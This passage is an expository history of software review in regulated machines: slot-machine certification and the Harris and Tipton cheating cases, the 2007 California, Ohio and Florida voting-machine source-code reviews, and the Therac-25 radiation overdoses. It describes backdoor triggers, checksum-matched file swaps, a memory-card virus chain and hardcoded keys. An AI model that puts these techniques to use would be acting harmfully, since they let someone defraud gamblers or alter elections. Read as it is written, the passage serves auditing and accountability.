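Only a licensed manufacturer may change an approved machine, and it needs the Board's written permission first. A new game on an approved platform usually counts as a modification, and so does almost any change to a control program. The manufacturer goes back to a laboratory for certification and describes every change to the Board in both technical and lay terms. The Board won't accept change logs produced by programmers' tools. The laboratory must report any change that the manufacturer left out, so the Board can check the manufacturer's honesty as well as its code.

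In an emergency, when a machine is malfunctioning or someone is cheating it, the Chair can approve a fix orally, and the manufacturer then has 15 days to file the paperwork. Changes to artwork and sound generally need no approval.

### Laboratories that the manufacturer pays

Private laboratories such as Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) do much of the world's slot machine testing. In Nevada, the manufacturer chooses a registered laboratory and pays it a negotiated fee, and the state has no say in the amount. This spares taxpayers the cost but gives the laboratory a reason to please the manufacturer, a problem that also arises with voting-system laboratories.

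The Nevada Gaming Control Board tries to limit this. A laboratory and its staff may not have a financial interest in any manufacturer or casino, or help design a machine. Staff who join from a manufacturer must wait a year before inspecting any product they worked on there. The laboratory must use test methods that the Board has approved, report any attempt to influence it, and let the Board into its premises at any time. The Board can also end a laboratory's registration, which would end its business in Nevada.

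These rules seem strongest against obvious conflicts of interest, such as a manufacturer owning a laboratory. They do less to stop a laboratory from competing for customers by being quick and lenient, although the approved methods should limit how lenient it can be. Laboratories may also sell consulting services to the manufacturers whose machines they test, as long as they give no hint of how to design a machine.

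### Reading for cheats in Ontario

Under the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario's *Gaming Device Control Programs*, a code reviewer must follow the program from the moment it asks for a random number, or takes a skilled player's input, to the moment it determines the result. Nothing else may influence the result or bypass those inputs. The reviewer must also account for every other place where the program uses a random number, and confirm that the program contains no cheat code or hidden features.

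Suppose a programmer had added a trigger to the invented machine above:

```
add this bet to last_eight_bets
result = spin_reels(random_numbers)
if last_eight_bets == [1, 3, 2, 5, 1, 4, 4, 2]:
    result = THREE_SEVENS
pay(result)
```

A reviewer who traces the result through the code from beginning to end will find the line that overwrites it. The reviewer doesn't have to guess the arbitrary sequence of bets that triggers it, because there is no legitimate reason for a player's past bets to affect the reels. This is much easier to look for than a carmaker's defeat device, since an engine has many lawful reasons to respond to time and temperature.

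Ontario is less strict about who reviews the code. An accredited laboratory can certify the review, but so can anyone the supplier authorises who wasn't directly involved in developing the machine. A colleague of the developers may well find honest mistakes, but it is hard to see why the public should rely on one to report fraud by their shared employer.

### American Coin

According to Nevada's regulators, the American Coin Machine Company put rigged slot machines in 60 locations around Las Vegas between 1986 and 1989. Its three partners lost their licences. Two paid fines of $362,500 each, and the third, Frank Romano, paid $275,000 and later tried to get his licence back. Larry Volk, an informant for the regulators who knew about the cheating, was murdered after the case was settled. The Las Vegas Sun's *Romano contends Board didn't reveal evidence* mentions computer programs that fixed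 the machines, but not how the programs worked or whether the state had approved them.

If the rigged programs went through approval, they would be the clearest failure of code review in this history, but a better review would not have caught them if American Coin swapped them in afterwards.

### The inspector who rigged the machines

Ronald Harris worked for the Gaming Control Board, whose agents connected laptops to slot machines in casinos to check that the machines were working properly. Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops, the Las Vegas Sun reported when a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. When an agent checked a machine, the laptop installed a cheat that made a particular sequence of bets bring up a jackpot.

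Certification could not have caught this, because the software was altered after approval. Testing the altered machines probably would not have either. If the trigger is a sequence of eight bets, each of one to five coins, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, possible sequences. An inspector who plays 10,000 games with random bets has about a 2.5% chance of hitting the right one. Ordinary gamblers are even less likely to hit it if the cheat picks an irregular pattern, since many people bet the same amount over and over.

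A laboratory could automate the test and play a million games, which would trigger the cheat two or three times on average. But the invented machine above would also pay about 125 legitimate jackpots in those games, and nobody would notice two or three more.

Nevada now requires one kind of slot machine, the kind that involves skill, to compare its actual payback with its theoretical payback every 10,000 games. The machine stops if the difference exceeds four percentage points three times in a row. One false jackpot of $1,000 in a block of 10,000 one-dollar games would raise the payback by ten percentage points, but only for that block, so a cheat who then moved to another machine would not trigger the stop. Prosecutors calculated from tax forms that Harris's group took at least $42,000 in jackpots, but said that nobody knew the true amount.

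### Predicting an honest machine

By late 1994 Harris had written a program that predicted the results of some electronic games, which let him cheat without tampering with the machines. That December he and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, won $10,000 from a Las Vegas keno machine in under five minutes. Then they went to Atlantic City and hit a $100,000 keno jackpot at Bally's Park Place. The authorities arrested McNeal at the casino before it paid him, and Harris when he landed back in Las Vegas. The arrests exposed the whole scheme, including the rigged slot machines in Nevada.

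Outsiders have done the same thing. Traditional cheats attacked the coin slot, for example by feeding in quarters faster than the machine could count them or by dangling one on a fishing line. *Russian Gang Helps Casino Owners Discover Slot Machine Flaw* (Fountain, 2017) describes a crew who worked out that slot machines aren't always governed by chance. *Hacking Slot Machines by Reverse-Engineering the Random Number Generators* (Schneier, 2017) also covers attacks of this type. The attackers need the random number generator's formula, which they can recover by taking apart a machine of the same model, and enough observed results to find the generator's position in its sequence.

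This attack works without changing the approved software, so checking that a machine runs the approved version won't reveal it. A code reviewer would see the formula but would pass it if it met the standard. The weakness was in the regulators' requirements, and the cryptographic rules in Ontario and Nevada address it directly. However, a machine approved in Nevada before 2027 can still lawfully use a weaker generator.

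### Eddie Tipton's lottery computers

The Multi-State Lottery Association built random number generators and sold them to its member state lotteries, which own it. Eddie Tipton, the association's head of information security, wrote the software and rigged it so that he could predict the winning numbers for draws on a few dates.

The technical details come from an investigator's sworn account in a Wisconsin case, Freymiller (2016), in *Criminal Complaint*. Wisconsin received its three machines in 2004 and retired them in 2013. A consultant, Herb Delahanty, later found that one file in them diverted the program to a predictable routine when three conditions held together:

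- it was day 147, 327 or 363 of the year
- it was after 8 p.m.
- it was a Wednesday or a Saturday, the days on which the state held its Megabucks drawing.

The routine then calculated the winning numbers from facts such as the machine's name and how many numbers the game drew. Delahanty recreated the conditions of four past drawings on the original machines, and they produced the same winning numbers. On average, the conditions would affect fewer than one of the about 104 Megabucks drawings each year.

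An auditor who tested the machine at a random moment would have had about one chance in 2,500 of meeting the conditions, and even then would have seen six ordinary-looking numbers. Only someone who repeated the draw under the same conditions, as Delahanty did, could have seen that they weren't random.

According to Delahanty, the association would have submitted its code for outside verification, but the file in Wisconsin's machines was not the one it had submitted. Robert Rhodes, a friend of Tipton's who cashed a winning ticket worth $783,257.72 after tax, told investigators how Tipton said he had done it. Tipton compiled the code on camera while an outside auditor watched online, Rhodes said, but still managed to insert his own file, which had the same size and checksum as the real one. A checksum is a simple total that programmers use to catch accidental damage, and a skilled person can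 make two files match. As far as anyone knows, doing the same with a modern cryptographic hash is impractical. Rhodes was repeating what Tipton had told him and was a defendant cooperating with prosecutors, so some details may be inaccurate.

If this account is accurate, the auditor's mistake was letting the suspect compile the software. Nevada's laboratories have to attest that the reviewed code produces the software under test, which is a better safeguard if they build the software themselves. Tipton's job made things worse, because he attended a few of the Wisconsin lottery's regular security audits.

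Tipton was caught through his own greed, not through an audit. In December 2010 he bought a winning Iowa ticket worth $16.5 million, although his job barred him from playing, according to Courthouse News. Rhodes then tried to claim the prize through third parties. Iowa never paid it and opened a criminal investigation. *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (Culler, 2017), filed by a ticket buyer, lists allegedly rigged drawings going back to a Colorado jackpot that Tipton's brother won in 2005. Tipton later confessed to rigging drawings in five states. CBS 58's *Wisconsin Lottery Investigating December 2007 Megabucks Lottery Draw* reported that, while Wisconsin was investigating, its lottery assured the public that independent validators had confirmed the integrity of its current generators. That assurance meant something only if the validators had examined the software in the machines,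 and not just the software they had received.

### What the laboratories catch

Honest mistakes also get through code review. In 2009 a gambler named John Kane was using a bug in the Game King, the most popular video slot machine in Las Vegas, to collect one jackpot after another. As with Harris and Tipton, the winnings led to the discovery. After about three months, they made staff at the Silverton casino suspicious. The Board sent two engineers to examine the machine the following Monday, according to Reason's *Bug in Video Poker Machine Leads to Federal Hacking Case*.

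None of this shows how well the laboratories do their job. Every certification report in Nevada must describe the problems the laboratory found and how the manufacturer resolved them, so the Board could presumably count them. But the rules for laboratories don't require anyone to publish a total, and they treat information from each certification as confidential. The Board may post a list of machines whose approval it has withdrawn, but that would reveal only problems that surfaced after approval. The public is unlikely to hear about a rigged program that a laboratory stops, whereas one that pays out can lead to a criminal trial.

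Harris altered machines after approval, and reviewers never saw Tipton's file. Code review may deter cheats from submitting rigged code, or some may have submitted it without being caught. The public record isn't enough to tell which.

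## Voting machines: the state source-code reviews of 2007

In the early 2000s, private laboratories called Independent Testing Authorities checked the software in American voting machines against federal standards, and states drew on their reports when deciding whether to approve the machines. Three major systems in California had passed this process. In the summer of 2007, researchers working for the state examined them for less than two months and concluded that one person could infect a single machine with a virus that could spread to every machine in the county.

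### What the laboratories had not examined

According to Lake County News' *Voting machines*, the earlier certifications didn't test security. In a report for California, Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006) studied part of the software in Diebold's voting machines, partly because the laboratories that covered the rest had not thoroughly reviewed the machines' scripts, small programs in a language called AccuBasic. Harri Hursti, a Finnish investigator, had also shown in Leon County, Florida, that Diebold's paper-ballot scanner could be tampered with through its removable memory card.

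VSTAAB's *Security Analysis of Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (2006) describes flaws that would let an attacker take complete control of the scanner, change vote totals or swap candidates' names. The researchers called the bugs classic ones that only a close reading of the source code could have found. The county's usual post-election checks would not detect an attack, and only a recount of the paper ballots, such as the state's 1% manual recount, could reveal it.

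That recount is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Suppose a county has 500 precincts and recounts five of them, chosen at random. If an attacker has altered the results in 50 precincts, the recount has only about a 41% chance of including an altered precinct.

Nine days after the California report, the testing laboratory CIBER completed a code review for Diebold, *Source Code Review and Functional Testing* (2006), which is marked as containing Diebold's proprietary information. Outsiders had long complained that states were buying "certified" machines when no one had published the analysis behind the certification.

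### The leaked Diebold code

Independent researchers were first able to read the source code of a major American voting machine because its manufacturer failed to keep it secret. In January 2003 someone obtained the code for Diebold's AccuVote-TS touchscreen machine from one of the company's internet sites, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Security Experts Question Leading E-Voting System*. Bev Harris, who wrote a book on electronic voting, announced the find. That July, three researchers then at Johns Hopkins University and one from Rice University released their analysis of the code. At the time, 37 states used Diebold's systems.

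Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues analyzed 49,609 lines of code dating from April 2002 in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (2004). They confirmed that it was a complete program by compiling it and running it on ordinary Windows computers. They did not have the code for the county server that adds up the votes.

Each voter inserted a smartcard from a poll worker, and the machine cancelled it after they voted. The cards had no cryptographic protection, so a voter could program one at home that the machine would accept, and vote as many times as they liked. A homemade card could also show partial results or end the election early. When machines sent results over a phone line, neither end verified the other's identity. The researchers also saw no sign of a process to stop a Diebold programmer from adding malicious code, which is how Eddie Tipton rigged his lottery computers.

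The researchers noted that outsiders could have discovered even the most serious of the attacks available to voters without the source code. Diebold denied that the attacks were possible. It said that an independent testing group had certified its code and that it saw no need to give proprietary code to everyone who asked.

Maryland then hired two firms, SAIC and RABA, to check the findings, and Ohio hired a third, Compuware. All three supported the researchers. Many of the flaws were also in the newer machines Maryland had just bought. In a mock election, RABA's testers altered smartcards so a voter could vote more than once.

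*Report Claims Very Serious Diebold Voting Machine Flaws* (2006), a post on the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker, describes a serious attack that depended on the machine's hardware and that several well-known studies had missed. An examiner who reads only the voting program can't see a weakness in the hardware it runs on.

### Bowen's power to withdraw approval

In 2007, Debra Bowen, California's Secretary of State and chief elections officer, ordered a "top-to-bottom review" of the state's voting systems. State law required her office to review systems periodically and allowed it to withdraw approval from any that proved defective or unacceptable.

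Bowen also faced a legal deadline. A reader's comment below Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review* quotes the statute, under which a withdrawal had no effect on any election held within the following six months. California had moved its presidential primary up to 5 February 2008, so she had to decide by 3 August 2007 for her decision to apply to it.

California Secretary of State Debra Bowen notified the manufacturers on 26 March and gave them 30 days to submit their materials, according to electionline (2007). The manufacturers were to pay most of the expected $1.8 million cost. Eight certified systems were subject to the review, but the researchers examined only three, from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Government Technology's *Findings Released in California's Top-to-Bottom Voting System Review* reports that the manufacturers of four others declined because they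 did not expect any county to use those systems after 1 January 2008, and that Election Systems & Software (ES&S), which made Los Angeles County's InkaVote Plus, missed the deadline for submitting its source code.

The threat of losing approval therefore worked on companies that wanted to stay in the California market. Companies that were leaving had nothing to lose by refusing, and nobody in this review read their code, even if Californians had already voted on their machines.

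### How the researchers worked

The state contracted with the University of California, which assembled 42 researchers from around the country. David Wagner of Berkeley oversaw the teams that read source code and documents. Matt Bishop of Davis oversaw the red teams, who tried to break into the systems, and the accessibility reviewers, who included volunteer voters with disabilities. The document reviewers had the laboratories' reports and the results of the state's own certification tests. The California Secretary of State (2007) planned for the document, code and red teams to consult one another regularly. Bowen's office dropped some of its draft criteria because no law had explicitly required manufacturers to meet them.

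Sequoia's system had the most code, more than 800,000 lines in eight programming languages. Blaze, Cordero and colleagues received it on 7 June and had to report by 20 July. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (2007) estimates that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour. At that rate, eight people reading 40 hours a week for six weeks would have covered about a quarter of the code.

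The team chose to read the parts of the code that mattered most for security and to test the claim that the system was safe from tampering. Once they had found strong evidence of a weakness in one part, they moved on to another. A static analysis tool helped, but it produced many false alarms and didn't work with every language, so the team did most of the work by hand.

The review also had to protect the manufacturers' secrets. The Sequoia team worked in a windowless room in Berkeley that even the university's cleaners could not enter. It had an alarm, a safe for the disk drives, and a network with no internet connection. When the review ended, the team destroyed all the proprietary material. The public report described each weakness and its consequences, while file names, function names and line numbers went into a confidential annex. This let voters and county officials learn what was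 wrong with the machines without seeing Sequoia's code.

The state released the red teams' reports in late July and held its public hearing on 30 July, but it did not release the source-code reports until 2 August, the day before Bowen's deadline. Speakers at the hearing therefore had not seen the most detailed evidence.

### Diebold: a virus that travels with the votes

Diebold's machines stored votes on memory cards, which poll workers took to county headquarters for counting. The software that read the cards contained buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for. In one example from Wagner's August 2007 slides, the code reserved space for a single character and then wrote an entire file name into it. The extra data overwrites neighbouring memory, which a skilled attacker can exploit to run their own instructions on the computer.

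Wagner, in *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, sets out how a virus could use such errors:

1. An attacker writes malicious data onto one memory card.
2. On election night, officials load the results from that card, and the data infects the county's computers.
3. Before the next election, the county's computers write malicious code onto the cards for all the polling places, and the cards infect the voting machines.

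One of the system's passwords was "diebold". The machines also stored votes in the order people cast them, with the time of each vote. Anyone who saw the records and had noted the order in which people voted could work out how each person voted.

Techdirt's *Even More Trouble For E-Voting Firms* (2007) reports that Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, was amazed that many problems Diebold claimed to have fixed in 2003 were still there. Reading the code had exposed the problems in 2003, but nobody with authority over the company had made sure it fixed them.

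### Hart: devices that trust one another

Hart's system connected voting machines, poll workers' consoles and county computers through networks. *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007) found that most components treated any device that connected to them as trustworthy. A voter could plug into an unprotected network link at the polling place, take over voting machines, and read or add votes. A poll worker could use a maintenance connection to replace a machine's software. The researchers stressed that Hart had designed these features on purpose, so a search for programming errors alone would have missed them.

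Hart supplied a program called SERVO that counties could use to check that the software on their machines was correct. But an infected voting machine could take over the computer running SERVO, and that computer could then install malicious software on every other machine the county connected to it. The team confirmed some steps of this attack but ran out of time to test it from start to finish.

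Hart's system shuffled its vote records to hide their order but also wrote a checksum of each record to a log in the original order. Someone with both files could match the checksums and undo the shuffling.

### Sequoia: one set of keys for every customer

Sequoia's machines also stored results on removable cartridges. Blaze and colleagues found that a poll worker carrying a cartridge back to the county office could change the votes on it and, in some cases, add votes for other precincts. Cryptography should have prevented this, because data can be sealed with a secret key so that nobody without the key can alter it unnoticed. But Sequoia had written virtually all its keys permanently into the software, and apparently used the same ones in every machine it sold. An attacker could extract them from a machine in another state and use them against every California county that had bought the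 system.

Sequoia had also invented its own method of encrypting passwords, which only added a few fixed letters to the end, so that "sekret" became something like "sekretXYZ". The team could not find any place in the system where the cryptography was effective.

All three companies had made similar mistakes, which suggests that the federal standards and laboratory tests had not covered them. Blaze (2007), in *California voting systems code review now released*, was struck by how ordinary most of the flaws were and couldn't explain how any of the systems had passed certification.

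### Flaws that the review was unlikely to find

The reviewers looked mainly for mistakes. At the hearing, Bowen said she had not asked them to look for malicious code or examine past elections, according to The BRAD BLOG's *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen’s ‘Top-To-Bottom Review’ of Voting Systems*. Blaze and colleagues warned that their method was particularly unlikely to find a deliberately hidden back door. They could not rebuild Sequoia's software from its source code, and they did not check that the code they read matched the program in the voting machines. A dishonest manufacturer could have submitted clean code, as Tipton reportedly did with his lottery software.

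Blaze argued that a deliberate back door would have been largely unnecessary because attackers already had so many unintended ways in. That is true for outsiders and poll workers, but it doesn't show that no one had added a back door.

The schedule made the review even less thorough. Bishop complained that some documents arrived on 13 July, too late to help the red teams, and that some useful software never arrived. Schneier, who quoted him, thought California was lucky that the machines were bad enough to fail a rushed review. He warned that a manufacturer could learn to stall until time ran out, then claim that its system had survived vigorous testing.

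### The objection about election procedures

Manufacturers and county officials objected that the review had ignored how counties run elections. According to ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security*, Hart complained that the researchers had "unfettered access" to its documents and source code, which a real attacker would not have. Sequoia called the procedures unrealistic. Harmon (2007), in *E-voting machine vendors, election officials slam review*, reports that speakers at the hearing said the review had failed to consider how officials would respond to attempted vote-rigging.

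The criticism was accurate about the method. Bishop (2007) explains in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the teams deliberately assumed nothing about the safeguards that manufacturers, the state or counties might have adopted. Blaze and colleagues also conceded that they had not examined any county's procedures, and that those procedures heavily affected whether the flaws were a practical threat.

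The reviewers replied that secrecy would not have kept attackers out, because a sophisticated criminal could probably have found the same flaws without the source code. They added that counties' locks, seals and two-person rules seemed to be based on the assumption that the software was much safer than it was. The Diebold virus supports the second point, since it would spread through the normal handling of memory cards. A county that guarded its machines perfectly after the infection and loaded every card as the manual directed would still have spread the virus. The objection is stronger for attacks that require someone to be alone with a machine, because good supervision can make those difficult.

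### What Bowen decided

On 3 August Bowen withdrew approval from all the reviewed systems and immediately approved them again with new conditions. Government Technology explains that she did this mainly to put every rule for a system into one document. Every county had to adopt stricter security and check results more thoroughly after each election.

| System | Decision | Effect on counties |
|---|---|---|
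| Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens | Approved again with conditions | Early voting, and one machine per polling place for voters with disabilities |
| Hart electronic voting machines | Approved again with conditions | No limit on the number of machines |
| ES&S InkaVote Plus | Approval withdrawn | Not usable until ES&S submitted to a review |

The limits on touchscreens most affected 21 of the state's 58 counties. Most voters there would now use paper ballots, which scanners count and people can recount by hand.

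ES&S then submitted to a review. The California Secretary of State lists source-code and red-team reports on InkaVote Plus dated 2 October 2007, and a conditional approval dated 2 January 2008, five weeks before the primary. The threat of losing approval had not made ES&S submit its code in time, but losing approval led it to do so within two months.

### Ohio's review

Ohio ran a similar review, called EVEREST, later that year. According to a statement on the website of Hall, who had been one of California's document reviewers, researchers from Pennsylvania State University, the University of Pennsylvania and the security company WebWise had both source code and voting machines from Diebold (by then renamed Premier), Hart and ES&S. The study lasted nine weeks, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *EVEREST Report* (2017). The study gave independent researchers access to ES&S's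 wider range of products, which California had not reviewed.

Jennifer Brunner, Ohio's Secretary of State, announced in December that the state's systems had "critical security failures". California had responded to similar findings by accepting flawed machines with restrictions, but Brunner recommended that Ohio give up touchscreens altogether. The BRAD BLOG's *‘Critical Security Failures’ Leads Ohio Sec. of State to Recommend Ban* reports that she also wanted to remove ballot scanners from polling places and count paper ballots centrally, because each scanner gave attackers another point of entry.

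### Florida's search for 18,000 missing votes

Florida hired a team led by Florida State University to investigate a narrower question, whether a software fault had caused missing votes in a congressional race. In November 2006, about 18,000 people in Sarasota County voted on ES&S touchscreens but recorded no choice in that race. These "undervotes" made up more than 13% of the ballots, three to ten times the usual rate in other races, and fewer than 400 votes separated the two candidates. According to SAIT Laboratory's *SAIT Software Review Team Participates in the Florida Thirteenth Congressional District Election* (2007), state officials had never before asked academics to review source code in an audit of a contested federal election.

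ES&S cooperated much more than the manufacturers in California. Two of the machine's programmers spent a day and a half answering questions, and the company supplied the source code side by side with the machine instructions made from it. *Software Review and Security Analysis of the ES&S iVotronic* (Yasinsac, Wagner and colleagues, 2007) lists the faults that might have caused the undervotes and describes how the reviewers tried to rule out each one. They traced the program from startup, through the voter's choice, to the stored ballot.

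The machines' logs contained a suspicious error message, "Invalid Vote PEB". A PEB is a cartridge used to operate the machine. Another study had found that machines with the message tended to have more undervotes. The Florida team traced the message to a harmless bug and to certain actions by poll workers, and concluded that neither had caused any lost votes.

The team unanimously concluded that the firmware had not caused the undervotes. It considered other explanations but did not settle on one. The ballot put this race on the same screen as another with many more candidates and no prominent heading, so some voters may have overlooked it. The undervote rate fell after poll workers began reminding people to check their ballots. A bitter campaign may have led others to skip the race, although that would not explain why the rate was different on postal ballots and in neighbouring counties.

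The finding depended on the county's machines running the code that ES&S had handed over. Rubin (2007), in *The FSU report on the ES&S iVotronic used in Sarasota County*, noted that the team could analyze only the software that was supposed to be on them. Felten, writing on Freedom to Tinker, thought the cause needed further investigation, including an examination of the machines themselves. He also pointed to the security flaws the team had found along the way.

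Florida's team could give a useful negative answer because it had a specific question to investigate. It could test each theory against symptoms, logs and voters' complaints. The California researchers could report the flaws they found but could not vouch for code they had not read.

Florida's contract also kept some findings from the public. The team put flaws that could not have affected the undervotes into a confidential appendix for the state, and the state could pass the details to ES&S. This kept a list of weaknesses from attackers, but other states that used the same machine had to rely on Florida or ES&S to warn them.

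### What changed afterwards

Some flaws survived repeated reviews. Nextgov's *Studies find coding flaws persist* reports that the Californian researchers confirmed that manufacturers had not fixed problems from earlier years. In Florida's separate review of Diebold's software for state certification, Gardner, Yasinsac and colleagues (2007) also tested protections that the company had added to its ballot scanner. *Software Review and Security Analysis of the Diebold Voting Machine Software* reports that an attack with a rigged memory card, which could swap two candidates' votes, still worked in the laboratory.

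Blaze had predicted that fixing individual errors would not be enough. The integrity of the count depended on many computers and cartridges that many people handled, so almost any bug could become a security problem. He thought the systems needed a complete redesign, which no manufacturer could finish before the next election.

California continued to commission code reviews. For one of them, atsec (2016) examined an ES&S system using static analysis and a search for publicly known vulnerabilities. Elsewhere, the reviews did not force states to replace their machines. Until 2019, South Carolina kept using the touchscreen model from Sarasota and Georgia kept using Diebold's, the family of machines that the Johns Hopkins researchers had criticised in 2003.

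Federal rules moved towards what those researchers had recommended, a paper record that each voter can check. In February 2021 the Election Assistance Commission, which oversees federal testing of voting systems, adopted version 2.0 of its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG 2.0). The guidelines require "software independence", meaning that an undetected software fault must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. A machine can meet this requirement by producing paper ballots that voters verify and officials can count by hand.

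The guidelines are voluntary unless a state requires them, and adopting them did not cancel approvals under older versions. They make the outcome less dependent on a laboratory finding every flaw, provided that officials compare enough of the paper records with the machine's count.

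## Medical devices: from the Therac-25 to infusion pumps

Older radiation therapy machines had interlocks, circuits and mechanical locks that kept a dangerous beam from firing even if the computer made a mistake. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, left many of these out of its Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six people massive overdoses of radiation, and three of them died of the overdose or its complications.

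The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let AECL sell the Therac-25 after a premarket notification, a procedure in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. FDA staff do not normally read the product's software as part of this procedure.

### What AECL left out

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account, based on lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files. The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, using about 100 times the current of electron treatment, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays, absorbing many of them. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam's path for X-ray treatment and replaced them with beam-spreading magnets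 for electron treatment. A third position, used to line up the patient with the beam off, held a mirror and a lamp.

A full-strength beam was dangerous if the turntable was in the wrong place. On the older Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. On the Therac-25, the software both moved the turntable and checked its position. One programmer had written that software over several years, starting from code for an earlier machine.

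AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong beam energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

### Eight seconds in Tyler

In March 1986 a patient at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, was due to receive 180 rads of electrons. (A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed.) The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of 202.

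The operator was used to such interruptions and pressed the key to proceed. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected the message to appear only during its own development work, and the hospital had no useful explanation of it. Later simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across. The machine's dose reading was low because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it.

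The program ran several tasks at once, and they communicated through shared variables. The sequence was roughly this:

1. The operator typed "x" and reached the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stored "X-ray" and marked the prescription as complete.
2. The set-up task looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to adjust the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stored "electron".
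4. The turntable task read the new value and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The set-up task finished with the magnets, found the prescription marked as complete, and moved on without looking up the settings again.

The machine was now ready to fire an X-ray-strength beam with no target or filter in the way. Programmers call this kind of bug a race condition because the result depends on the order in which events occur.

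The programmer had foreseen that an operator might edit the prescription while the magnets were moving. In simplified form, the code was:

```
watching = true
for each magnet:
    while waiting for this magnet:
        if watching and the mode has changed: start again
    watching = false
```

The last line is in the wrong place. It should come after the program has set all the magnets, but it takes effect after the first, so the program ignores any edit made after that. AECL moved the line and added a check that the cursor was still at the bottom of the screen.

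AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. The hospital began using it again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually reproduced the malfunction by editing quickly, though Hager had to practise before he could do it at will. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

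The Therac-20 had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine, because beginners made many mistakes and corrected them in odd ways. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced the tripping to this bug. The hardware had stopped the beam each time, so nobody was hurt.

### One pass in 256

The second overdose at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, had a different cause. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient, and then gave the "set" command to return it for treatment. While the machine waited, the program repeated a set-up test several hundred times:

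```
set-up test:
    check_needed = check_needed + 1     (one byte: 255 + 1 gives 0)
position check:
    if check_needed is not 0: confirm the turntable's position
```

The programmer intended any nonzero value of a one-byte counter to mean that the turntable still needed checking. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give his command at one of those moments. The beam came on with the turntable in the mirror position, and the patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads over two attempts instead of 86.

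If each command lands on a random pass, a tester would need about 770 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this fault once, and would also need a reason to try the command from the mirror position. AECL repaired the fault by setting the variable to a fixed number instead of adding one to it. A reader of the source code could have found the error in minutes, but only by looking at the right few lines and asking how high the counter would go.

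### AECL's denials

After the first overdose, in Georgia in June 1985, the clinic's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. Engineers told him it could not. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, that July, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it never managed to make the switch fail. It replaced the switch arrangement and told hospitals the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

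In early 1986 the Yakima hospital reported an earlier patient's burn. AECL replied that no malfunction or operator error could have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the machine's claimed improvement in safety was one reason the staff had not suspected it. Hager says AECL told him after the first Tyler accident, eight months after the Hamilton accident, that it knew of no overdoses. Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL had no system for following up such reports, so the denials may have come from disorganisation as much as dishonesty.

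Regulators depended on the same company for information. Until Congress changed the law in 1990, US rules required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. A government study cited by Leveson and Turner found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures that occurred in hospitals. The FDA first heard about the accidents in Tyler from the Texas health department.

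Canada's radiation regulator came closest to preventing the later accidents. In November 1985 it asked AECL to fit an independent sensor for the turntable's position, as a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had already recommended. AECL did not do so. Such a sensor would probably have prevented the second Yakima overdose if it had been connected to an interlock.

### What the FDA demanded

The FDA's main powers applied once someone had identified a defect. Under a US law on radiation-emitting products, it could declare the Therac-25 defective, order AECL to notify its customers, and require a corrective plan subject to the agency's approval. It did all three after the Tyler accidents. AECL had written to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch underneath. That letter hadn't described the defect or the hazard, so the FDA made AECL write again.

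AECL then revised its plan five times in just over a year. The FDA asked how the company developed its software, what the requirements were, and how it tested changes. AECL answered that it had no single test plan because it had tested hardware and software together over many years. Its quality manager had said the software had 2,700 hours of testing, but under questioning he explained that he meant hours of use.

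An FDA reviewer who read AECL's paperwork closely noticed that the test results for the Tyler repair showed the opposite of what AECL claimed. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and it agreed to repeat the test. The FDA also insisted on clearer error messages and on testing after every change to the software.

After the second Yakima accident, an FDA official wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not find every way the software might fail. The FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25, and the halt lasted until August 1987. The FDA also demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final plan added a circuit that would cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing.

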